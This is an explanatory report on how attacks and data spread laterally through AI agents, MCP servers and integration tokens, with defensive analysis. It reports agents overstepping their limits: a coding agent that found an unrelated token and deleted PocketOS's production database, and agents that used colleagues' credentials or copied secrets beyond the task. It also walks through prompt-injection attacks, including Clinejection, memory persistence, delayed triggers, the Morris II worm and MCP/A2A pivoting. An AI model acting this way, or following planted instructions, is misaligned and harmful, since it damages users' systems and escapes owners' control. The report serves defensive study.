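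The attacker probably obtained the token through another AI agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort issues on their public GitHub repository. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, showed that it had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could give it instructions. The path he found crossed four boundaries:

1. An outsider's right to open an issue was enough to put instructions in the agent's context.
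2. The agent's permission to run commands gave the outsider control of an automated job on a build machine.
3. That job could alter a cache, a store of reusable files, which a nightly publishing job would later load.
4. The publishing job had access to the tokens for releasing Cline's software.

The agent did not need the publishing token, because it could alter files that a more privileged job trusted. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise this kind of shared mechanism.

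Khan tested the attack only on a mirror of Cline's repository, according to an update quoted by the AI Incident Database. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that someone else found his test before he announced his findings and used the weakness to steal Cline's secrets. Cline's post-mortem describes the route through the cache and confirms that the npm token was exposed. Schneider thinks the attacker very likely followed the whole path, but notes that the advisory does not establish this.

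| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text in an issue could control the sorting agent | Khan's demonstration on a mirror |
| An outsider used this weakness against Cline | Conclusion of the separate investigation; not established by the advisory |
| The outsider reached the npm token through the cache | Inference from Khan's demonstration and Cline's post-mortem |
| An unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 with a compromised token | Confirmed by the advisory |
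| Version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw | Confirmed by the advisory |

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January, but the company did not act until he disclosed it publicly on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. If the attacker did steal the token through the agent, they must have planted the instructions before Cline removed the jobs, more than a week before the unauthorised release.

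Cline also tried to replace its credentials after the disclosure, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, even though the exposed token still worked. Revoking it on 9 February would have prevented the release even if the attacker already had a copy.

### Instructions that take effect later

*The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes two ways that planted text can stay in a system. In the first, the text sits in an email, document or calendar entry and has no effect until a user asks about something that leads an agent to retrieve it.

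In the second, the attacker gets the text into the agent's long-term memory, which the host adds to every conversation. In a September 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, a web page planted instructions in the chatbot's memory, and those instructions made it leak data from later conversations. Deleting the web page would not have removed the copy in memory.

Attackers can also hide instructions that are triggered by a later event. Some hosts prevent an agent from choosing new tools while it processes untrusted text. An attacker can get past this by making the instruction take effect only after the user's next harmless message, such as a thank-you. The tool call then appears to be a response to what the user typed.

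Attackers can update their instructions. In an October 2024 demonstration, planted memories made ChatGPT keep checking GitHub issues for new commands. Only two of the 36 attacks in the paper involve this kind of remote control.

### Spread between agents

One agent's output can become another's input. For example, the first agent might save a summary in a shared database, and the second might read it a week later and follow an instruction that the summary preserved. The person who planted the instruction needs no access to the database or the second agent.

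*The Promptware Kill Chain* classifies lateral movement by the boundary that the instructions cross. On one device, the instructions may pass between agents within an application or lead an agent to control other applications. In a demonstration against Google Assistant, instructions in a calendar invitation could make the assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. The attacker needed only to send the invitation, because the assistant already had permission to control the devices and open other applications.

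Instructions can also spread between devices, including those of different users of the same application. Morris II, a self-replicating "worm" for email assistants, demonstrated this in March 2024. A malicious email made an assistant copy the email's instructions into its outgoing messages, where other people's assistants could read them. The worm used each assistant's permission to send email for its owner.

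Instructions can also pass from one application to another. In an August 2025 demonstration called AgentFlayer, text in a ticket from Jira, a project-tracking service, led the code editor Cursor to leak credentials that it could reach with its own access.

A worm keeps spreading only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose a compromised assistant emails the worm's instructions to 10 other assistants. If 5% of recipients follow the instructions and copy them into their own emails, each infection leads to an average of 0.5 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If 20% do, each infection leads to two, so the number of new infections doubles each round until the worm runs out of assistants to reach.

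One defence compares an agent's input with its output to find text that copies itself. It requires few changes to the agent, but it acts only after the first infection, and attackers can reword the text to avoid detection.

The paper's 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026, so they do not include the Cline compromise. Lateral movement occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025–26. These counts, which total 11, match the paper's list of individual attacks.

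The paper is less consistent about how many attacks completed at least four of its seven stages. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while the individual cases add up to 22. The figure of 15 matches the number from 2025–26 alone.

These counts do not show how often criminals use the technique. The paper covers a selection of prominent cases, and the 11 with lateral movement were researchers' demonstrations. The rising share partly reflects what researchers chose to test. It also depends on a broad definition of lateral movement, since in four of the 11 cases the paper lists the method as abuse of the agent's permissions, with no copying from agent to agent.

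### Commands passed over MCP and A2A

Some systems use MCP to connect agents to tools and the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol to let agents delegate tasks to each other. In October 2026, news reports described attacks that combine the two protocols. For example, the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes agents infecting each other with commands through trusted connections.

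The research behind these reports is *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. It argues that the security models of MCP and A2A each assume the protocol operates alone, and it presents three ways to exploit this. An attacker could use MCP to influence an agent that others trust, impersonate an agent over A2A to reach MCP tools, or plant text through one protocol that changes what an agent does through the other.

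Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft by the same researcher for the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out one such attack:

1. An agent reads planted instructions.
2. It uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service.
3. It delegates a task to a second agent, which treats the request as trustworthy because of who sent it.
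4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

In the third step, the instructions pass from one agent to another, and the attacker gains use of the second agent's privileges. The second agent may check a request from another internal agent less strictly than one from outside, and the request may not record that it began with text from an outsider. The finance agent that paid an invoice after receiving an incomplete request had the same problem.

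This is so far a hypothesis about how connected agents could fail, and the draft describes movement between protocols as a subject for further analysis. The researcher tested a scanner for flaws in individual MCP servers, but only on servers built for the purpose, and does not claim to have validated it on systems in real use.

The October reports also covered flaws that organisations had confirmed and fixed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Mohiuddin found server-side request forgery (SSRF) in MCP servers from five organisations, including Google, JPMorgan Chase and the French government's digital directorate. SSRF lets an attacker make a server contact an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as one inside a private network. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently.

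INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a vulnerability record for the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, lists a malicious prompt as one way to trigger the flaw. This supports the second step of the attack, in which planted text leads an agent to reach an internal service through an MCP server. The fixes are not evidence that one agent passed a malicious command to another.

Antipov recommends that developers treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorisation for sensitive actions. The receiving agent would then have to check whether the original user had permission for the action, even when the request came from a known agent.

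## Compromised MCP servers and stolen integration tokens

The attacks described so far began with an agent reading text written by an outsider. Attackers can also start at a connector, meaning the MCP server or other integration that links an agent to a service. They might control one server and use the agent to reach the others, or make a server send requests from inside a private network. They might also steal the access tokens that an integration stores for its customers. They need to mislead a model only if they go through the agent.

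### Servers that share an agent's context

Most hosts put every connected server's tool descriptions and results into one context. In an example from *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a user connects a weather server and a banking server to the same assistant. The weather server cannot query the banking server, but it can supply text that gets the assistant to do so.

An attacker who controls the weather server has two advantages over one who plants text in a support ticket. In a typical host, the model receives the descriptions of all available tools at every turn, so instructions the attacker puts in a tool description can reach it even if the user never asks about the weather. The server also receives whatever inputs the agent sends with a call. If the agent includes an account balance in a request for a forecast, the attacker has the balance. The attacker can therefore use the weather server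 both to instruct the agent and to collect data the agent gets from any other connected server.

Zhao and colleagues list "information overcollection" among the attacks open to a malicious server, in which a tool's description demands inputs that the tool does not need. A user might notice if a weather tool required a bank balance. *SOPE*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a method that avoids such mismatches by selecting private details that suit the tool. A flight-booking tool, for example, could plausibly ask for a passport number. The method can turn any harmless MCP server into one that collects private data.

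Users often install the malicious server themselves. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an attacker publishes a server with "official" and "paypal" in its name, and the model may choose it over PayPal's real one. Most hosts start every registered server whenever they launch. If the settings also allow automatic updates, the developer of a harmless server can later replace it with a malicious version. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% included instructions to run code straight from a GitHub address without verifying it.

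The usual connection checks do not show whether a server is safe to use. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a valid encryption certificate proves only that the host reached the address it requested, and OAuth establishes what the user may do at the server. Neither establishes whether the organisation permits that server to supply tools, or how sensitive the data it receives may be. A host that admits a server usually admits every tool the server lists, including any added later.

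Attackers can also exploit the way uncompromised servers work together. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case from Snyk Labs in which one server fetched web pages and another converted files to text. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to read a local file through the file server and send it out through the web server, although each call was valid by itself. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) notes that servers that check each of their tools separately similarly miss what happens when tools exchange files or share a conversation.

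### The weakest-link property

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, also from ICML 2026, tested what an attacker can collect after compromising one of an agent's servers. The compromised server offered a covert logging tool. Agents called it on their own initiative at a rate of 90.7% across 360 interactions, and the tool captured every banking operation they carried out through another server.

The experiment began with a server that was already compromised, so these figures measure how easily an attacker can then obtain data, not how often attackers compromise servers. Logging may also be an unusually good disguise for a malicious tool, because business software constantly records what it does and a model has little reason to treat one more log as suspicious. A tool with a less ordinary purpose might succeed less often.

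The paper concludes that the least secure connected server limits the confidentiality of everything the agent can access, which it calls the weakest-link property. If a customer connects a bank's well-secured server and a hobbyist's poorly secured weather server to the same assistant, the account data is only as safe as the weather server.

A group of MCP servers connected to one agent is at best as secure as its weakest server, because an attacker can get in through any of them. Suppose an agent has 10 servers and each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that all 10 stay safe is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.3%. If any compromised server can capture the others' data, bank records on one of the servers face an 18.3% risk instead of the 2% risk from their own server alone.

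Real servers do not fail independently. Several may use the same software library, run on the same hosting platform or come from the same developer. In the extreme case, all 10 depend on one package and an attacker can compromise them only through it. The chance of any compromise is then 2% instead of 18.3%, but the attacker gets all 10 servers and the credentials they store. If the servers failed independently, the chance of losing all 10 would be practically zero. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the chance of a compromise and understate the damage it can do.

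Assigning every server the same 2% risk also hides which server adds the most risk. If nine servers each have a 1% risk and the tenth has an 11% risk, the average is still 2% and the combined risk is 18.7%. Disconnecting the tenth server cuts the combined risk to 8.6%. With 10 equal servers, disconnecting one only reduces it from 18.3% to 16.6%.

### How the risk grows with more servers

Maloyan and Namiot measured what happens as an agent gains servers, with one of them always under the attacker's control:

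| Share of attacks that | 1 server | 2 servers | 3 servers | 5 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Affected another server's operations | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

They used three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The upward trend is more likely to hold, because each new server gives the attacker more tools to misuse. *Trivial Trojans* describes the attack surface as growing exponentially with each server. The number of ordered pairs of servers grows only with the square of the number of servers, but that is still too fast for most reviews to keep up.

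Maloyan and Namiot also tested how much the attack depends on data passing between servers. With no restriction, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Blocking all flows between servers cut the attack success rate to 8.7%, but it also cut task completion to 61.8%. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation helped much less, with 47.2% of attacks still succeeding.

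The claim that MCP itself makes attacks more successful is less convincing. Cross-server attacks succeeded in 19.7% of trials when the agent called the same tools directly, without MCP. An agent that calls tools directly usually also puts all the results into one context, so the shared context cannot explain the whole difference between the success rates with and without MCP.

Some of it may come from features that ordinary tools lack, such as MCP's sampling feature, which lets a server ask the host's model to write text. In the December 2024 version of the protocol that Maloyan and Namiot analysed, a server could label its request as the user's own words. None of the three hosts they examined showed users the difference, and attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time.

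The host is mainly responsible for keeping servers apart. TechInformed reports that the MCP specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to hosts, clients and servers because the protocol cannot enforce them. *Trivial Trojans* points out that MCP's documentation only recommends approval prompts like Claude Desktop's, so another host could make every call without asking the user.

### Server-side request forgery

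The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns of risks that "established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address". This is a fair description of the risks from servers that share a context, but less so of server-side request forgery (SSRF), a familiar weakness in web software that many MCP servers also have.

Firewalls often admit or block a request based on its source. In an SSRF attack, the attacker's request comes from a permitted server, so the internal system responds. If the server passes the response back, the attacker can read it. If not, delays and error messages may still reveal which internal systems exist.

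MCP servers are natural targets for server-side request forgery (SSRF) because they often fetch things for callers, and companies often place them where they can reach internal systems. A company may have intended its server to contact only its ticketing system, but an attacker using SSRF can make it send requests to anything its network allows. Rules on outgoing traffic can limit which systems the server can reach.

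A particularly valuable internal address is that of the cloud's metadata service. This service gives programs on a cloud machine temporary credentials for the company's storage or databases, so the machine doesn't have to store a permanent password. Only that machine can reach the service, and older versions accept a request as legitimate because it comes from there. Newer versions also require the program to obtain a session token first, which blocks many simple SSRF attacks.

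An attacker who can make an MCP server request and return these credentials gets every right the company gave the machine, which may include access to systems the MCP server never uses. The attack begins by using the server's network position, but the attacker can then log in as that machine from elsewhere.

### The mcp-atlassian flaw

The open-source server mcp-atlassian connects agents to Jira and Confluence, an internal wiki. Atlassian sells both but did not write this server, which had more than 4 million downloads by early 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-27826 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in versions before 0.17.0. Anyone who could reach the server over HTTP could, without logging in, make it send requests to an address of their choice.

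According to the entry, this flaw could expose the machine's credentials in a cloud deployment. In any HTTP deployment, an attacker could explore the internal network or insert content into the tool results that a model reads. That content could carry instructions, so the flaw could also allow indirect prompt injection.

The flaw was in the code that handles a request before any tool runs, so reviewers could have checked every tool on the server and missed it. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports that the server's HTTP mode accepted connections from any network by default and required no login. An attacker might be on the same café Wi-Fi as a developer's laptop, or control another program in a company's private cloud.

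The attacker does not need the victim's Atlassian token, because the attack uses only the server's network position. It also doesn't require a model to follow injected instructions, so it is more reliable than prompt injection. Pluto Security found a second flaw that let callers write files anywhere the server's process could write. An attacker who combined the two flaws could run their own code on the machine.

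Pluto Security had seen no attacks using either flaw when it published its findings. The project's maintainer released a fix on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the company first made contact, but a four-month-old packaged copy on Docker Hub was still vulnerable. In a talk proposal for the security conference TROOPERS, the company's researchers argue that similar weaknesses recur across MCP servers and will make them attractive targets for lateral movement.

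A survey of live servers partly supports the claim that these flaws recur. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and reported SSRF findings on 29 of them (7%). One sign was a slow response to a request for an internal address, as when one server took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Such a delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but not that it would have returned credentials.

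Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of these used API keys or fixed tokens, so not all of them were open. In one of the July scans, 106 of 464 servers offered tools to callers with no credential.

Three days later, 193 of these 464 servers had disappeared, so many were probably short-lived experiments. The scan did not cover servers inside company networks, which may be better maintained but often have access to more valuable systems.

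### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, held OAuth tokens that connected it to many customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. In August 2025, an intruder used stolen copies of these tokens to take data from the customers' Salesforce accounts.

The intruder crossed several boundaries:

1. **Salesloft's code.** Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user.
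2. **Drift's cloud environment.** The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' integrations.
3. **Customers' Salesforce accounts.** From at least 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data.
4. **Further systems.** The intruder searched the exported data for credentials that would open other systems.

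After Salesloft's September update, CyberScoop reported that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or reached its AWS environment.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the intruder queried records of support cases, accounts, users, and sales opportunities. Google's Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials, and it saw the intruder look for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Support cases are a plausible place to find these because people sometimes paste a password or key into a ticket when asking for help.

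Google's Mandiant unit had not seen anyone use these further credentials in its investigations at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Google's evidence therefore shows that the intruder moved from Drift into Salesforce and tried to prepare to move further, but not that the intruder did so.

On 9 August the intruder also used tokens for the Drift Email integration to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

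Estimates of the damage differ because they count different things. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce said the theft had affected a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The 22 are a minimum, since other affected companies may not have announced it, and the 700 may include organisations that lost nothing.

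Drift was an AI agent, but its model played no part in the theft, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. By Schneider's test, this was ordinary identity-based movement, because the intruder held the tokens and used them directly. Checking each token's audience would not have stopped the theft either, because the intruder presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce.

The theft left some of the usual signs of a stolen credential. Many of the IP addresses that Google published were from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The intruder deleted query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still search them for unusual activity under Drift's account.

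Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. A refresh token lets an integration obtain new access tokens without asking the customer again, so the intruder could have continued if only the access tokens had been revoked. Google said the attacks stopped after the revocation. But any passwords in the exported data remained usable until their owners changed them.

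Each customer had approved one connection between Drift and its own Salesforce account. Drift stored the tokens for these connections together, so one break-in exposed hundreds of companies at the same time. The 18.3% calculation leaves out this kind of linked failure.

### Asana's cross-tenant flaw

A bug in a shared server can expose data on a similar scale without an intruder. On 4 June 2025 the work-management company Asana found a flaw in its MCP server that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another. That data could have included task details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

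The flaw broke the separation between tenants. UpGuard (2025) notes that the incident was not caused by an outside attack, and that the flaw exposed only projects, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. Asana had launched the server in early May, so the exposure could have lasted about a month. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana disabled the server from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it, so customers had to reconnect their agents by hand.

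## Boundary crossings with no attacker

A bug in a server exposed Asana's customers. An agent can also carry a secret out of the place that protects it while doing what the user asked, even when every server works correctly and nobody has planted instructions. If somebody has left a credential in a file the agent can read, the agent may use it to reach a system nobody connected the agent to.

### Planted credentials on eight trusted servers

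Li and colleagues built the MCPHunt benchmark (April 2026) to measure how often agents copy secrets across a boundary during ordinary work. They gave an agent eight trusted MCP servers, which provided files, code history, a database, stored notes, a web browser, a web page fetcher, a command shell and the time. The tasks resembled office and software work, such as migrating a project, writing a report from a database or preparing a deployment script.

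The researchers planted fake credentials in the workspace, formatted like real API keys and passwords. Each was a unique string, so a program could track it by searching the inputs of every tool call. A run counted as a transfer if the agent read a credential in one place and later wrote it across a boundary, for example through a different server or into a different location.

Of the 147 tasks, 108 follow nine routes from a source to a destination. Another 27 are similar, but their wording doesn't direct the agent to sensitive data, and 12 are harmless controls. Li and colleagues ran each of five models on 723 combinations of task and workspace, for 3,615 runs in all. The rates below come from the 387 runs per model that used the main sets of markers.

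The other runs were controls. In one set, the researchers repeated the 108 tasks with GPT-5.4 using different made-up credentials. The model transferred secrets in 20.4% of these runs, compared with 25.9% for the original credentials. That gap could be due to chance, so the behaviour does not seem to depend on particular strings. A second set used credentials in the format of test keys. The scoring rules treat those as safe whatever the agent does, so the 0% rate is not evidence that the detector avoids false alarms.

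### Required and avoidable transfers

If a user says "Copy everything to project_beta", the agent has to copy the passwords too. But if the user asks for a handover document with "everything my replacement needs to know", the agent can explain where the team keeps its passwords without quoting them.

Li and colleagues labelled every task before running any experiments. They define a transfer as required if the user asks for a word-for-word copy, the source contains credentials that the agent cannot separate from the rest, and replacing those credentials with placeholders would violate the instruction. They count all other transfers as avoidable, and only avoidable transfers as safety failures.

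| Model | Avoidable transfers | Required transfers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 71.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 88.9% | 92.2% |

Agents missed some required transfers because they failed to finish the task or never opened the source. Task completion poorly predicted a model's discretion. MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and had the highest avoidable rate, while GPT-5.2 completed the second most and had the lowest.

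Whether a crossing is required or avoidable is partly a matter of judgement. In one task, the user asks the agent to keep a database in sync with the team directory, a web page that also lists people's API keys. GPT-5.4 read the page, found a table of API keys in the database and updated it with two keys from the page. Li and colleagues count this as avoidable, but a user who stores API keys in a database might well want the sync to include them.

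They describe the avoidable rate as an upper bound, because they count a task as avoidable unless its wording clearly asks for a transfer. Two outside annotators later labelled all 147 tasks and agreed with each other on 138.

The markers also vary in sensitivity. When GPT-5.4 wrote a status report from a project dashboard, it included the administrator's email address in all three runs. Each run counted as a safety failure, although copying a database password would be much more serious.

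### The route matters more than the model

The route that data took was a better predictor of avoidable transfers than the choice of model. In a statistical comparison across all five models, the route accounted for 62.2% of the explained variation and the model for 32.0%. GPT-5.4's results show how much the routes differ:

| Route | All transfers | Avoidable transfers only |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to local file, database or notes | 74.4% | 66.7% |
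| Through several systems in sequence | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Database to file or notes | 28.2% | 15.2% |
| Configuration file to script | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Code history to file | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| File to document | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Incidental exposure | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In "incidental exposure" tasks, the agent comes across a secret unrelated to its work, such as a password file stored near the code it is writing tests for. GPT-5.4 never copied such a secret, but there were only 39 runs per route, so the true rate could be as high as 9%.

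Every transfer between files came from a task that required it, so the overall figure for that route overstates the risk. On the browser route, most of the problem remains after excluding required transfers, and GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 14 of the 21 runs where it could have left them out.

Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder to handle because they mix secrets with useful content. An agent that queries a database can request names and roles without the column of API keys, and it can leave a password file unopened. A web page arrives as one block of text, so the agent has to pick out the secrets. Li and colleagues also suspect that models have learned from many examples of web scraping that aimed to capture everything.

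Agents can complete a task without copying the secrets they read. In one task, the agent has to write a monitoring report based on an administrator's page that contains a database password and a service token. GPT-5.4 copied both into its report in all three runs, but GPT-5.2 completed two of its three runs without copying either.

The secrets in this benchmark usually ended up in another file, database or command within the test workspace, so a transfer is not necessarily a leak to an outsider. In a real company, the harm would depend on who can read the new copy. A status report may go to the whole team, and a deployment script may go into a shared repository. Extra copies also help later intruders, such as the one who searched the records stolen through Drift for passwords and keys.

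### Telling the agent to leave secrets out

Li and colleagues tested three additions to the agent's instructions. The first was a general reminder about privacy. The second named types of secrets, such as passwords and API keys, and told the agent to redact them. The third also explained the risk of moving data across boundaries and gave examples of safe reports.

For GPT-5.4, the avoidable rate fell from 13.9% with no addition to 8.1% with the reminder, 1.4% with the redaction rules and 0.3% with the detailed instructions. The last figure is one transfer in 288 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be close to 2%. Even at the measured rate, an agent performing 1,000 similar tasks a day would make three or four avoidable transfers.

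The other two models that they tested improved less. These figures include both required and avoidable transfers, from one of the three workspaces:

| Model | No addition | Privacy reminder | Redaction rules | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

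A company that wrote good instructions for GPT-5.4 and then switched to a cheaper model could lose much of their benefit, even if the instructions stayed the same. Instructions influence the model but don't guarantee that it complies, so Li and colleagues also piloted a guard outside the model that blocks writes containing the markers.

GPT-5.4 completed about 80% of its tasks at every level of instruction, but this rate may miss failures caused by the added caution. It mainly measures whether the agent read the source and produced the requested file, so a migrated project might count as a success even if the agent had removed a key that the project needs to run. This may have happened in some runs, because transfers through several systems fell from 48.7% to zero with the detailed instructions, and 15 of the 39 runs on that route normally involve tasks that require the secret.

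### What the benchmark leaves out

The researchers wrote all 147 tasks themselves and matched them to real business workflows only afterwards. They ran each model once on each combination of task and workspace, and did not include email, cloud storage or automated build systems. The rates are therefore a better guide to which routes need attention than to how often a particular company's agents copy secrets.

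The detector finds only exact copies of a marker or of a distinctive part at least 10 characters long, so it would miss a password that the agent encoded or described in other words. To estimate how much it missed, Li and colleagues had another language model examine 150 runs in which the agent had read sensitive data but the detector had found nothing. The model flagged 12 (8%). None of the 12 contained a complete marker; four revealed fragments, and eight only named a type of secret or its location. The detector therefore undercounts disclosures, but those it missed in this sample were mostly mild.

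### Credentials left within an agent's reach

When one agent copies a password into a file, another agent may later find it. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to move an old database to a new structure, reusing the existing configuration. All four opened a file of production credentials and wrote the live database address and login into the migration script. They could have kept the login's value out of the script by using the name of a setting instead.

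Stray credentials are already common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. Private repositories and developers' own machines probably hold many more.

An agent that can read files and send web requests can use any working token in those files. Each token gives the agent a connection that nobody approved, and the agent can then do whatever the token permits, even if it has nothing to do with the agent's task. An administrator reviewing the agent's access may miss these connections, because such reviews usually cover the ones that somebody set up.

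People have long left tokens in files for scripts to use. An intruder who gets in could use those tokens, but a conventional script uses only the token its author specified and stops if that token fails. An agent may try to work around the failure by looking for another token.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production storage volume belonging to PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations and payments. The agent had found a token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, on the user's machine, and it used the token to delete the volume without being asked. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts, which agree on these facts.

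The founder's account, by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the most detail on how the agent got there:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS kept separate from its live system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
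3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom web domains.
4. It used the token to delete the volume through Railway's API. The volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent started with a task in staging and crossed into production using a token that PocketOS had not meant it to have.

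Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account. Crane blames Railway, writing that it did not offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This statement, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the record of what happened even if the explanation is wrong.

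The agent also quoted a safety rule it said it had broken. The rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking code changes, unless the user asks for them. It does not mention API calls. Its purpose clearly extends to deleting a database, but the agent would have had to infer that.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding what newer records it could from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover the deleted data. It later recovered the data and changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on its dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted at the time of the recovery that Cursor and Anthropic had not made similar statements.

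### How often agents exceed their task

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three recent models in a similar situation. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one as the user, asking the agent to submit its changes to a shared repository. The agent's own credential did not work, but a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Each model used the colleague's credential in one to six of the 100 sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across that credential, so the rate was probably higher in the sessions where it did.

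Developers have also seen this in real use. Lim and Neo cite a case reported by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still at a low rate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

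Agents are less likely to exceed a task when the user states its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. Most users don't write such a statement, and they can't list every file or token an agent might come across.

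The program that runs the model also makes a large difference, but it is unclear which programs are safest. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had out-of-scope rates of 0.2% to 4.5% depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three other programs. In *SNARE*, by an overlapping team, OpenHands had the highest average rate, 36.2%, while the other three averaged 11.2% to 16.1%.

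The two benchmarks measure different things. *SNARE* also counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, even a harmless one, and it concentrates its runs on the scenarios that most often cause trouble. Its overall rate of 19.5% therefore shows how often the researchers could provoke out-of-scope actions, and the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

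## Scoped credentials for agents and MCP servers

PocketOS created a token to manage web domains, but Railway's API accepted it for any operation in the account, including deleting PocketOS's database. A scoped credential works only for a limited purpose, so an agent or thief who obtains it can do less with it. MCP bases authorisation for remote servers on OAuth, which provides several ways to set these limits.

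### What an access token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed records made up of fields called claims. A service that receives one checks the signature to confirm who issued it, then uses the claims to decide whether to carry out the request. Five kinds of information limit how far someone can move with a token:

| Part | What it records | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
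| Audience | The service for which the token was issued | Use of the token at other services |
| Scope | The operations the token permits | What its holder can do at the service |
| Lifetime | When the token expires | How long a stolen copy works |
| User | The person whose rights apply | Whose data the holder can reach |
| Actor | The program acting for that person | Which programs can use the person's rights |

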